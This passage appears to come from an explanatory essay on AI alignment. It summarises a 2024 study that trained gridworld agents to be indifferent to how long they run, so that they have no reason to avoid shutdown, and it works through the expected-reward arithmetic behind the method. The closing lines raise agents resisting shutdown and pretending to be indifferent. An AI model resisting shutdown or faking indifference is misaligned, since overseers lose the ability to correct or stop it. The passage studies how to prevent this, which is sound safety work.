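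We would expect this if many preferences fit the same graded behaviour. A model can get the same score on a familiar test whether it has learned only what to do in that test or something broader. The advice and the explanations seem to have made the broader lesson more likely. That is a serious problem for any argument that treats all training-compatible goals as equally probable, though it doesn't show that the lesson would persist in a much more capable system with a lot to gain.

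In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley and colleagues (2024) tried to directly train agents to have preferences between trajectories of equal length but none between longer and shorter ones. An agent like this should work well for as long as it runs, without caring how long that is. They put simple agents in small grids with coins to collect and a button that delayed shutdown. The reward for collecting coins shrank if the agent kept choosing the same episode length.

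A simplified version shows why this works. Suppose an agent plays two episodes, each worth 1 point, but the second is worth only 0.9 if it is as long as the first. The agent doesn't remember the first episode when it plays the second, and it chooses the long version each time with probability p. Its expected total is

2 − 0.1 × [p² + (1 − p)²].

An agent that always makes the same choice gets 1.9, while one that tosses a coin gets 1.95. Earlier we saw that no utility function over action-observation histories makes tossing a mental coin strictly better than every fixed choice, but that result assumed the agent could respond to its whole history. An agent that could remember the first episode would alternate and get 2.

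The trained agents learned to collect coins effectively at each length while choosing almost at random between lengths. Agents rewarded only for coins didn't learn this indifference. So training can produce preferences that remove one reason to avoid shutdown in agents that still pursue results. But these agents only navigated small grids, and they couldn't discover why they were being rewarded or gain anything by pretending to be indifferent.
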